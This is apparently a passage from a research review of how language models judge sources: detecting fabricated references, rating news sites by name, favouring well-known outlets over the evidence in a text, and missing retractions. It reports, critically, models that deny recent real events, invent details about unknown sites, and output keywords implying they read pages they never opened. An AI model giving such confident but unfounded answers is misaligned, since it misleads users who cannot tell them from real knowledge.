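Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did about as well on the recent papers as on the old ones. They may be well calibrated, meaning here that they don't take unfamiliarity as a sign of fabrication, or they may have memorized the papers. Kim and colleagues inferred that Opus 4.7's cutoff was October 2025 at the latest. But according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the model's training data runs to January 2026, so all 300 genuine papers could have been in it. Sonnet 4.6's data runs to August 2025, which would cover many of them.

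To separate the two explanations, Kim and colleagues gave three models the titles and years of 150 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and asked for the authors and venue. They counted a paper as recalled if at least half of the distinct surnames across the model's list and the real one appeared on both. They also had each model judge the full references as usual. If memory explained the low false-positive rates, the models should have accepted mainly the papers they recalled.

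GPT-5.1 recalled none of the papers and flagged 92% of them. Sonnet 4.6 recalled 10% and accepted 87% of those. It accepted 50% of the papers it couldn't recall and often abstained on the rest. Opus 4.7 recalled 29% and accepted 91% of those, but it also accepted 84% of the papers it couldn't recall. Kim and colleagues conclude that Opus's low false-positive rate is largely due to calibration, though they don't rule out memorization.

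This conclusion is plausible but not very secure. A model may know that a paper exists without being able to name its authors. Opus also detected 72% of the bad references in the recent set. Even if it caught all 58 that the benchmark classes as easy, it must have caught about half of the other 90, which include real papers with the wrong venue or another paper's authors. It probably couldn't have done that without knowing something about the papers.

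A well-calibrated model should also abstain sometimes, but Opus answered "uncertain" on only 1% of the 150 papers. When it didn't know a paper, it mostly assumed that the reference was valid. This assumption is nearly always right if 2% of references are bad, but it would also make Opus more likely to accept a well-made fake of a recent paper. Opus's result probably comes from both memory and this assumption.

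A test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggests that the resistance isn't limited to Anthropic's models. On a sample of 300 references from the recent set, it wrongly flagged 36% of the genuine ones, compared with 29% for Sonnet 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.1 in the same round of tests. Kim and colleagues didn't run the recall test on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it too may have remembered the papers.

Changes in the hosted models make all of these figures less certain. In May, Sonnet's false-positive rate was 0.7 percentage points lower on the recent papers than on the old ones, and Opus's was 0.1 points higher. By September, the rate on the old papers had risen by 3.4 points for Sonnet and 8.2 for Opus, more than either difference in May. Comparing May's results on recent papers with September's on old ones would have made both models seem better at judging papers from after 2023.

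Sonnet's rate on recent papers also varied. It was 12.0% in early May, 29% on the smaller sample later that month, and 18.6% on the full set in July. The ranking of models tested at the same time is more reliable than any of these percentages.

### Denying that recent events happened

Chatbots make the same mistake about news. In January 2026 a chatbot denied that the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the Nobel Peace Prize, three months after the Norwegian Nobel Committee announced it. It would presumably also have rejected a genuine article about her prize as a source.

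A case like this shows that chatbots make the error in ordinary use, even about an event that newspapers around the world had covered, but not how often they make it, because people share striking failures rather than the thousands of unremarkable answers. The outcome may also depend on the version of the model, the wording of the question and whether the chatbot searched. HALLMARK's 300 papers give much better evidence of frequency, though only for one kind of source.

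An older example shows a better way to respond. When *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* was written, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023, which matched OpenAI's documentation. The paper reports that the model denied knowledge of any event from November 2023 onwards. Saying that an event didn't happen would lead a verifier to reject a genuine source, but saying that one has no information about it would not.

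But such statements are unreliable, because a model can deny knowledge it has or claim knowledge it lacks. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) therefore measures what models know separately from what they say they know. It tests them on 1,340 facts and asks them which facts they know from a larger set of 2,226.

### Reminding the model of its cutoff

If models reject recent papers because they don't account for their own training cutoff, a reminder might help. Kim and colleagues added a note to the prompt that the model's training data has a cutoff, and instructed the model to answer "uncertain" if the reference might be newer than that or if it couldn't recall the paper with confidence. They tested this on four models, using the recent set and 150 of the older references.

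| Model | Genuine recent papers flagged, standard prompt | Genuine recent papers flagged, with reminder | Abstentions on recent references, with reminder | Abstentions on older references, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 47.0% | 19.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 9.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |

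The false-positive rates of zero leave out abstentions, so they rest on very few verdicts. GPT-5.1 gave a definite verdict on only about 25 of the 448 recent references, and Qwen3-235B on one. Both also abstained on most of the older references, including many that GPT-5.1 had judged before. The note had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still flagged almost half of the genuine recent papers.

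Only Sonnet 4.6 responded to the reminder roughly as intended. It abstained on about half of the recent references but less than a tenth of the older ones, and its false-positive rate halved. A person would still have to look up about half of the recent references, but that is a sensible use of their time because the model has little information about those papers. The reminder also turns many false accusations into abstentions, and marking a real paper "uncertain" is much less unfair to its author than a false accusation.

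Because models differ, anyone who wants to use such a note should first test it on the model in question, with both old and new references. A simple program could do much of the same sorting, because a reference normally includes its year. The program could send everything dated from about a year before the stated cutoff onwards to a database or a person, and leave only the older references to the model. A fabricated reference can carry any year, but one with an older date would go to the model, whose memory is most useful for that period.

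## When a model rates a source by name, what is being measured?

A real reference can still come from an unreliable publisher, so people ask models whether a newspaper, journal or website is trustworthy, often giving only its name or web address. Most research on these ratings uses news sites, because organizations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check employ people to rate them, and researchers can compare a model's ratings with theirs.

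### Why the rating can't follow the source

A closed-book rating of a name can be written as

rating = f(name, prompt, weights)

A model without web access produces its rating from the name and prompt the user types and the weights fixed in training. Suppose the *Journal of Ward Practice*, the invented journal from the night-shift example, dismisses its editors tomorrow and starts to print anything for a fee. The rating would stay the same because the name, prompt and weights would not have changed. The same is true if a bad journal hires good editors. Repeated answers may differ a little because chatbots often choose their words partly at random, but this variation has nothing to do with the journal.

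A model that rates sources by name gives two sources with the same name the same rating. A hijacked journal therefore benefits from the reputation of the journal it copies.

A user can mention the dismissals in the prompt, but then the user has done the checking. A newer model may give a different rating, but it can reflect the dismissals only if its training data included writing about them.

Name-only ratings are often right because a source's past conduct affects what people write about it, and models learn from that writing. The rating therefore measures the source's reputation in the training data. That reputation matches the source's current quality if people wrote enough about the source and were right, and if the source hasn't changed since.

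### Nine models and 7,523 news sites

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) tested name-only ratings. The 2025 version covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all since replaced by newer ones. Each model received the web addresses of 7,523 news sites, one at a time, and rated each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answered −1 if it did not know the site. All nine gave reuters.com at least 0.9 and described Reuters as an established and reputable news organization.

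The expert ratings came from *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023), which combined six existing sets into one list. Yang and Menczer compared raters using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two raters order the sites. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

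On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the correlation between two models averaged 0.79, but the correlation between a model and the experts averaged only 0.50 and never exceeded 0.55. Correlations with the experts were somewhat higher, up to 0.62, when they included every site each model rated. The older GPT-3.5 also reached 0.50, so newer or larger models did not necessarily agree more closely with the experts.

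Within each family, the larger models were more likely to answer that they didn't know a site, and all nine models did so more often for unpopular sites. Smaller models tended to rate more sites and make more mistakes. Yang and Menczer manually checked 200 sites and found that some models confused a site with another organization and some rated a site they had failed to identify.

One of the confused sites was aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation. Five models identified it as the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address is aldf.org. Four of them rated it 0.8 and the fifth gave it a perfect 1. Another model identified it as an "American Lebanese Democratic Federation" and rated it 0.7, and the other three reported no knowledge of the site. The four identical ratings are all for the wrong organization, though they would look like strong agreement in a table of scores.

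The prompt affected the ratings too. Yang and Menczer had nine models rate the same 2,683 sites, whose audiences lean left or right in US politics, with and without one added sentence telling the models to answer as a Democrat, a Republican or an Independent. They then subtracted the experts' rating of each site from the model's. With the Republican role, all nine models favoured right-leaning sites, and with the Democratic role, all but one favoured left-leaning ones. Seven models also favoured left-leaning sites without any role.

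The Independent role brought every model's ratings closer to the experts' ratings than the default prompt did. It may therefore be a sensible setting for US news, but it only changes how the model uses its stored knowledge about a site.

### Sources that few people have written about

National newspapers in countries that get less international coverage are a harder test. Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, asked nine models to rate the country's 20 most popular news outlets. They compared the models' ratings with those of 32 people in journalism and media studies, many of them aged 18 to 29. As with the larger set of sites, the models agreed more with one another (average correlation 0.72) than with the respondents (0.45).

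These figures are much less precise, because with only 20 outlets, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.74. The respondents also saw only each outlet's domain name, so their ratings, like the models', measure reputation. If the two sets of ratings differ, the models may have misjudged the outlets, or the outlets may simply have a different reputation among young Bangladeshi media specialists than in the training data.

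The audit also found that six models favoured outlets linked to the Awami League, one of the two main parties. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the models supplied the party labels. The respondents classed 19 of the 20 outlets as independent, and the models' labels differed from theirs for 10% to 80% of outlets, depending on the model.

New websites have no reputation. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, asked GPT-5.5 to rate the credibility of 60 news domains as low, medium or high from its own knowledge. Half of the domains had appeared only after December 2024. GPT-5.5's ratings matched those of Media Bias/Fact Check for 56% of the domains, compared with 33% expected from guessing. A system that read the articles without seeing the domain name, and checked them against web search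 results, matched 92%.

That comparison favours the article-reading system, because the researchers had fitted it to Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of other domains. It had learned where that organization sets the boundary between medium and high ratings, which GPT-5.5 had not. In a broader test, GPT-5.5 was right only 59% of the time even with the domain name and up to five articles, so unfamiliar names can't explain all of its errors.

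Another result from Eldifrawi and colleagues isolates unfamiliarity better. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) describes a method that asks a model 18 questions about an outlet and classifies the outlet from the answers, which assumes the model already knows enough about it. Eldifrawi and colleagues applied a version of this method to 300 domains. It classified 85% correctly for factual accuracy, but most of its errors were among the 30 new domains.

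When a model knows nothing about a site, it can judge only the wording of its name. Media Bias/Fact Check gives gooddaytemple.com a low rating. Meta's Llama 3.3 also rated it low, but only because it had no information about the site and found the name vague. Google's Gemma 3 rated it medium and invented a food-and-clothing charity in Temple City, California, with a four-star rating from a charity evaluator. Llama's rating was correct, but it was based on no more knowledge of the site than Gemma's.

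### What adding the homepage changes

A model should judge a news site better after reading its homepage than from its address alone. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,286 English-language news sites, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable. Six models classified each site from the text of its homepage. The researchers then repeated the test with only the address and reported results for two of the models.

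They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If "reliable" is the label of interest, precision is the share of sites labelled reliable that really are, and recall is the share of reliable sites that get this label. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, and its maximum is 1. The baseline to beat is well above zero, however. Labelling every site reliable gives a precision of 52%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.68. Labelling every site unreliable gives an F1 of 0.65 if "unreliable" is the label of interest.

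| Model | F1 with address only | F1 with homepage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.79 |

These results show that a model can do fairly well without any content, so a good score with the homepage doesn't prove that the model evaluated the homepage. It may have recognized the outlet and given the same rating it would have given without the page, despite being prompted to judge only the page's contents.

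But the small gap doesn't prove that the models ignored the page. Two methods can reach the same F1 while making different mistakes, so GPT-4o mini may have relied on reputation in one test and on the text in the other. Checking this would require comparing its verdicts site by site. With the homepage, Gemini closed more than a third of the distance between its address-only score and a perfect one, so its gap isn't that small. A homepage also reveals little about some of NewsGuard's criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors, which limits how much any reader could gain from it.

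The two conditions also overlap, because the homepage text probably included the outlet's name in most cases. Experiments that keep the text fixed and change only the name can separate the influence of the name from that of the text.

In the address-only test, the prompt still included instructions to classify each outlet "based on its content" and to provide keywords from the webpage, with no option to decline. A user who saw the keywords could easily have believed that the model had opened the site.

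Loru and colleagues call this kind of risk "epistemia", which they define as "the illusion of knowledge emerging when surface plausibility replaces verification". The term fits Gemma's invented charity very well but the Reuters ratings less well, because people verified Reuters's reporting over many years and the models probably learned from what those people wrote. Both answers read alike, so users can't tell which one is based on real knowledge.

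The preprint *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) stated that statistical associations "replace contextual reasoning" in these models. The published version has the same F1 scores but says only that models "may rely on" such associations. The weaker wording is right, since we can't tell from the scores or the keywords how a model reached its verdict.

A second experiment compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with fifty non-experts at rating Italian-language news sites. Both the model and the people chose five of six criteria, browsed the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 sites that Gemini could retrieve, it identified all the unreliable ones but also rejected many reliable ones. The people's verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. Gemini rejected 77% of the sites that people had called reliable.

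Gemini and the participants both put factual accuracy first, but Gemini usually ranked transparency about ownership in its top three, while participants often ranked it last and cared more about tone and writing quality. Professional raters also check ownership, so on this point Gemini was closer to them than the participants were. The experiment is a poor guide to how models compare with human experts, because the participants were not experts and each rated six sites in a session of 15 to 20 minutes.

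### Why models agree with each other more than with experts

Yang and Menczer suggest that the models summarize descriptions of each source from their training data, and that these data overlap. A rough calculation supports the idea that the models share something the experts don't. If each model's ratings reflected only the experts' view plus errors unrelated to the other models' errors, two models that each correlate at 0.50 with the experts would correlate with each other at about 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. The observed correlation is 0.79. Shared training data is the most likely cause, though similar methods of training the models as assistants could contribute.

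Expert error probably doesn't explain the gap between the models' ratings and the experts', because the experts agree too closely with each other. Lin and colleagues found close agreement among expert rating sets, with a correlation of 0.81 between Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard. If the models correlated with each other at 0.79 only because they all tracked the true quality of the sites, each would correlate with the truth at √0.79, or about 0.89. Since the models correlate with the experts at 0.50, the experts would then have to correlate with the truth at only 0.50 / 0.89, or about 0.56. Two expert organizations that inaccurate, with unrelated errors, would correlate with each other at about 0.56 × 0.56 = 0.32.

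Errors in the expert ratings therefore can't explain most of the gap unless different organizations make the same errors. They might share some, because they use similar criteria, and a site that names its owners and publishes corrections can still get its facts wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that experts or models are accurate, but the experts, unlike the models, have looked at the sites.

Models may also have memorized the expert ratings, which are partly public. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) had three models rate 47 US and German outlets by name. The models' ratings correlated with Media Bias/Fact Check's at between 0.80 and 0.93, much higher than the 0.50 for thousands of sites. The researchers searched the models' explanations for the names of the rating organizations and surveys used in the study. At least one name appeared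 in 1.8% of the explanations from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, 0.04% of those from Llama 3.3 and none of those from Mixtral.

A model can repeat a rating without naming where it came from, so these low percentages are weak evidence against memorization, and Wenzel Neves and colleagues leave the question open. The lower correlation on the larger set makes it unlikely that models have memorized whole lists of ratings, but they may well have memorized the ratings of famous outlets. If so, a test on famous outlets would overstate how well a model judges obscure ones.

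In the same experiment, the models' credibility ratings of US outlets had correlations of only 0.08 to 0.26 with the American public's, and Llama's correlated negatively with Republicans' ratings. The models' ratings seem to reflect an outlet's reputation among professional raters much more than its reputation among the general public.

Whichever of these explanations is right, a rating based only on a source's name can't reflect later changes in the source, because the model relies on either a memorized expert rating or a remembered description, and neither updates. Comparing the model's ratings with expert lists can hardly reveal this problem, since the lists also record past assessments. If a site became less reliable last month, the model's rating may match the list's even though both are now wrong.

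### Reputation as evidence

Reputation is still evidence. A publisher that has printed careful work for decades will probably continue to do so, and Wenzel Neves and colleagues cite research suggesting that the accuracy and political bias of news sources seldom change. Human experts use reputation too, and Eldifrawi and colleagues list it among the factors that evaluators examine, along with the type of site and its transparency. Nobody has time to investigate every publisher from scratch, and a librarian should trust Reuters more than an unknown website.

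A model can therefore use a publisher's stored reputation as a source prior, the level of trust it starts with before it reads the text. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied models that read images of news pages. They consider most of this prior warranted, though the model they examined most closely overrated the *Daily Mail*.

Suppose half of the sites on a list are reliable, and a model calls 80% of the reliable ones and 20% of the unreliable ones "reliable". That label raises a site's odds of being reliable from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. Someone then opens the site and finds that it never publishes corrections, which in this example is true of 10% of reliable sites and 60% of unreliable ones. This observation divides the odds by six, more than offsetting the fourfold increase from the label, and the probability falls to 40%.

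As with checking references, asking more models adds much less than it seems to. If three models rate the site "reliable" and their errors are independent, the odds that it is reliable become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of more than 98%. If all three are repeating the same reputation, the probability is still 80%. The correlation of 0.79 between models suggests that the second case is usually closer to the truth.

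A published expert rating has advantages over a model's memory of one because it gives reasons and often a date, and the publisher can dispute it. A model's rating also comes with an explanation, but the explanation may be invented, and the age of the information behind it is unknown. Yang and Menczer warn that people can also manipulate reputation, for instance by setting up fake review sites that end up in training data. It is better to look up an expert rating where one exists. Otherwise, a name-only rating can help decide which sources to check first, provided "I don't know this source" is an allowed answer.

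## Does the source's name still count when the model can read the text?

A source's name usually still affects a model's judgment when the prompt includes the text, even though the model could judge the text alone. Experiments show this by keeping the text fixed and changing only the name. The size of the effect depends a good deal on the task.

### How a source swap works

Suppose a model has to choose the better of two paraphrases of one abstract, A and B. One carries the name of *The Lancet* and the other that of the invented *Journal of Ward Practice*. A single choice would prove little, because the model may like the wording of A or simply favour whichever text comes first. A source swap therefore presents the pair four times:

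| Shown first | Shown second |
|---|---|
| A, *Lancet* | B, *Ward Practice* |
| B, *Ward Practice* | A, *Lancet* |
| A, *Ward Practice* | B, *Lancet* |
| B, *Lancet* | A, *Ward Practice* |

Each name appears equally often on each text and in each position, so a model that always prefers text A picks each journal twice, and so does a model that always picks the first text. If the model keeps picking one journal more than half the time, the name must be the cause. This test doesn't show whether the model is wrong to respond to the name.

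### Preferences for outlets, journals and shops

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind on twelve models from six developers, most of them small models from 2024 and 2025. The models chose between news stories, research papers for a seminar, or products that had equivalent content but different source names. Several models, especially the larger ones, strongly preferred some sources over others, and those models ranked the sources in much the same order.

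The researchers also asked the models which of two sources was better without showing them any content. They calculated the percentage of comparisons each source won, then the standard deviation of these percentages. For GPT-4.1 Mini and US news outlets, the standard deviation was 29 percentage points when the model compared names and 18 when it chose between articles. Always following a fixed ranking would give about 29, so the model followed one almost without exception when it saw only names. The ranking had less influence when the model could read the articles, but it kept much of its effect.

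A model's stated preferences between sources can be the opposite of those its choices reveal. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour news outlets with fewer followers on X, but when choosing between articles it gave more weight to higher follower counts. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) made 195 comparisons of stated and revealed preferences across 13 other models. Stated preferences were significantly stronger than revealed ones in 139 cases and went the opposite way in 38. A rating based on the name alone is therefore a poor guide to how much the name will count once the model has a text to read.

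Some of the preferences Khan and colleagues found are sensible. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about medicine but only 19% when they were about computer vision. The electronics retailer BestBuy won 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. The models had evidently learned what each source is good for, as well as how famous it is.

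The models were less reliable at recognizing a source under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck, which is close to no preference. An impostor could exploit the same weakness by using a handle that resembles a trusted name.

Khan and colleagues also tested models on real articles, which differ in content as well as source. They used coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same news. The models chose the best of three articles with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Showing the names changed the choices substantially, and most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. They also chose articles from right-leaning outlets when the names were swapped for left-leaning or centrist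 ones. What looks like a political preference in a model's choice of news may therefore be partly a preference for certain outlets.

The origin of these preferences is unclear. Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name appears in the same document as "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News had a high count but a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks, so these counts don't explain the rankings.

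### The same page under another masthead

Liao and Cao measured the effect of a name on a finer scale. They showed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model images of news pages and asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" From the probabilities of the two possible answers they calculated

log-odds = ln(P(Yes) / P(No))

A log-odds of zero means the model is evenly split, and each additional unit multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 2.7. Across six neutral articles, the average was +6.32 with the *New York Times* masthead, or a 99.8% chance of "Yes", and −4.59 with the *National Enquirer* masthead, or about 1%. The difference of 10.91 means the odds of "Yes" were about 55,000 times higher with the *Times* masthead.

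The paper describes the layout as fixed, but it gives the four more credible outlets a broadsheet design and the other four a tabloid design. This probably matters little, because the two designs differed by only about 1 in log-odds on pages without a masthead.

The order of the outlets had a rank correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. But with only eight outlets, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00, so the agreement could be anything from weak to perfect.

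Liao and Cao then varied the text as well. Two versions of each article reported the same facts, but one named its sources and cited public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational wording. The table shows the average log-odds, with the corresponding chance of "Yes" in brackets.

| | Well-sourced text | Text with warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| More credible outlets | +4.87 (99%) | +1.58 (83%) |
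| Less credible outlets | −1.00 (27%) | −4.21 (1%) |

A better source name added about 5.8 log-odds and a better text about 3.3, so the name counted about 1.8 times as much. The model could still distinguish the texts. When Liao and Cao asked it whether the article cites specific named sources, records or figures, its answer depended almost entirely on the text.

The ratio of 1.8 depends on the choice of outlets and texts, so it isn't a general measure of how much names matter. Comparing the *Guardian* with the BBC would have given the name much less influence. The main question is also about the news source, so a human reader would reasonably consider the outlet's name too. With a differently worded question about trust, the range across outlets shrank from 10.9 log-odds to 3.3. The outlet's name outweighed the text in five of the seven models tested, with ratios from 0.44 to 3.44 across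 all seven, but a famous journalist's byline never outweighed the text.

### Finding the effect inside the network

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, 28 in this Qwen model, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. To find where the masthead influences the answer, Liao and Cao ran the model on the same article under the *Daily Mail* and *National Enquirer* mastheads. They copied one layer's activations from the *Daily Mail* run into the *Enquirer* run and let the model finish. If the answer moved toward the score from the *Daily Mail* run, those activations carried the outlet's influence.

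The researchers copied activations only at the last input position, where the model produces its answer. Copying from any of the first 17 layers changed almost nothing. Copying from layer 19 moved the answer 37% of the way, and copying from layer 21 moved it 85%. This shows at which layers the outlet's reputation reaches the answer, but earlier layers may hold it at other positions.

They next looked for a pattern in layer 20's activations that accompanies low credibility. Adding this pattern while the model read pages from the more credible outlets cut the gap between the two groups by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44 log-odds. The model kept about three-quarters of its sensitivity to the text, and its average verdict on badly sourced articles from trusted outlets changed from "Yes" to "No". This is good evidence that the model uses the pattern in its judgement. Adding the pattern is a crude remedy,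 though, because it makes the model more suspicious of any outlet it is applied to, whether or not that outlet deserves its reputation.

### Can an instruction remove the effect?

A sentence in the prompt worked better than changing the activations. When Liao and Cao told the model to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore the outlet, the gap fell by 89%, and the difference between well and badly sourced texts more than doubled.

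But Khan and colleagues had tried something similar with the AllSides articles and failed. They instructed the models, "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources", and told them to look at whether an article is well-rounded and provides evidence. This barely reduced the models' preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets, and sometimes increased it.

The texts may explain the difference. Liao and Cao's two versions differed in the features that the instruction told the model to weigh, whereas three professional articles about one event may be almost equally good, so the source's name could decide the model's choice. The models and the form of the question also differed, so only a test of both instructions on both tasks could settle this. Until then, it isn't safe to assume that an instruction to ignore the source has worked.

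### When a worse result wins

In real searches the texts are never identical, because each website offers its own items. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this in October 2026 with 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models acted as agents, searching the web for products, hotels or scholarly works and choosing from up to ten results. A judge model that saw neither web addresses nor site names checked which of the user's requirements each result met.

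The researchers compared results that met the same requirements, showing each list in every rotation so that position couldn't favour any source. They called a source preferred if its results won significantly more often than an average source's, and avoided if they won significantly less often. In scholarly search, all the models favoured the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers, and avoided Reddit.

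They then took pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the agent selected only one of the two. The table gives the median across models and types of search.

| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | Worse result won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

These figures overstate the influence of the name. The judge saw only titles and short excerpts, and a list of requirements can't capture everything that matters to a user. For example, a Reddit thread may cover every topic in a request for papers without being the kind of source the user wanted. Sources may also have earned their "preferred" label partly through qualities the list leaves out.

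Two controlled tests better isolate the effect of the name. When Song and colleagues hid web addresses and site names, the advantage of preferred sources shrank by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the disadvantage of avoided ones by 5.9. They also swapped the source names on pairs of results that met the same requirements. In scholarly search, models chose a result 9 to 21 percentage points more often under a preferred name than under an avoided one. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the result with the preferred name 57% of the time and the one with the avoided name 43%, so the name mattered but was far from decisive. The effect was much larger in shopping, at 19 to 65 points.

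Missing information explains part of the shopping result. One agent had to find a *Star Wars* shirt for under $50, and neither result gave a price. It chose the one from Walmart, citing "typical Walmart pricing". Song and colleagues tested five models on such pairs, and the models chose the preferred shop's product 69% to 96% of the time. Adding the same suitable price to both products lowered these rates by 3 to 28 percentage points, but all stayed above 59%. The models may have used the shop's name to guess other missing facts. Or they may have responded to differences between the products, which the test couldn't rule out because it didn't swap the shops' names.

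Telling the models that the shop's address has no relation to the price had almost no effect, but telling them that the less favoured shop is usually cheap lowered the rates by 7 to 23 points. It seems easier to replace a model's assumption about a source than to remove it.

A further experiment shows how such an assumption can arise. Song and colleagues trained three models to choose the better of two products, which were labelled with invented shop names. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later favoured that shop even when the products were equally suitable, choosing it 70% to 75% of the time. When it had the better product in half the pairs, they showed no preference.

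### When the name should count

A source's name is a reasonable guide when the text gives no way to decide between claims. Schuster and colleagues gave models two equally plausible but conflicting claims about invented people and places, each from an invented source. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. "Can't be answered" would often be a better response, but most models rarely chose it. Repeating the less credible source's claim could also reverse the preference, even though the repetition added no evidence.

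A model should usually give some weight to the source's name even when the text contains relevant evidence. Suppose 95% of one outlet's stories are accurate and 50% of another's, and that relying on anonymous sources divides a story's odds of being accurate by six. An anonymously sourced story then has a 76% chance of being accurate if it comes from the first outlet and 14% if it comes from the second, so a careful reader would still believe the first outlet's story despite its poor sourcing.

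Liao and Cao's model did something similar when it gave trusted outlets an 83% chance despite the warning signs, so that verdict isn't clearly an error. The warning signs also lowered the log-odds by about the same amount for both groups of outlets, as Bayes' rule would if the signs were equally informative for both. The experiment can't show whether the model gave the name the right amount of weight, because it didn't measure how often each outlet's stories are true.

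If a model can check an answer directly, the source's name should hardly matter. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) labelled the same answers as either the model's own or another model's. Across 40 model versions, the label changed the average rating by only about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. In a matched test of 34 versions, the models corrected every wrong answer under both labels. The labels named models rather than publishers, and a test with no failures can't detect small differences, but the results suggest that a source label has little effect on how a model handles an error it can detect.

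A model is wrong to let a source's name override evidence that settles the question, such as a price printed on the page, or to give weight to a name that is irrelevant to the user's question. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements under different attributions. DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with the same statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should hold the opposite view.

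Peer review is a harder case, because a reviewer can read the paper but can't verify all of its data. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini review ten papers under invented authors at different universities. Identical papers received lower quality scores when the listed authors were at less prestigious institutions, although the effect on rejections was smaller and less certain. Hiding the affiliations may not be enough, because GPT-4o mini identified who really wrote six of the ten papers without web access. The researchers had to alter titles and abstracts to prevent this.

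## What happens when a source the model knows has since changed?

A model's usual mistake with a source it knows well is to keep accepting it after a retraction, a sale or an amendment has made the model's stored knowledge wrong. It tends to make the opposite mistake with genuine papers that are too new for it to have seen, and rejects them.

This second mistake is harder to catch, because the title, authors and journal all match the model's training data. The reminder about the cutoff that helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 with new papers wouldn't help here, because a famous 2005 paper predates the cutoff even if a journal retracted it last month.

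### Papers, journals, websites and laws

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools with five papers retracted around May 2025. *Scientific Reports* had published one of them, a study of burnout and hair cortisol in health workers, in November 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a cutoff of January 2025, so it could have learned of the study but not of its retraction.

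A journal can lose its standing without changing its name. In 2023 the Web of Science, a major index of journals, dropped the *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health*, but web pages written before then still describe the journal as indexed. Problems can also surface after a change of owner. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) cites a Retraction Watch report about a publisher that retracted more than 450 papers from a journal it had acquired the year before.

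News sites change hands too. The Hairpin, a US women's website that closed in 2018, later reappeared under a new owner, publishing AI-generated articles. A model whose training data covers only the original site would base its rating on the old publication.

Laws change on a fixed date. Since 1 January 2025, German tenants have been able to object to a notice of termination by email, whereas before they needed a signed letter. Both rules come from the same section of the German Civil Code, so confirming that the section exists would not reveal an outdated answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, therefore argue that anyone evaluating legal AI should also check whether each authority is current for the date in question.

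### Retractions that the model could have known about

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini on 217 widely discussed articles. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had drawn corrections or serious criticism. The researchers gave the model each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to grade the research quality. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, and 73% of the articles received average grades between 3 ("internationally excellent") and 4 ("world leading").

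The cutoff explains very little of this, because the model's training data ran to October 2023 and only eight of the articles (4%) drew their first serious concerns after that date.

Grading quality is an indirect test, because a model might have learned about a retraction in training and not mention it. But retraction notices did affect the scores when they were in the input. The researchers accidentally submitted two further articles with notices in place of their abstracts, and these scored about 1.

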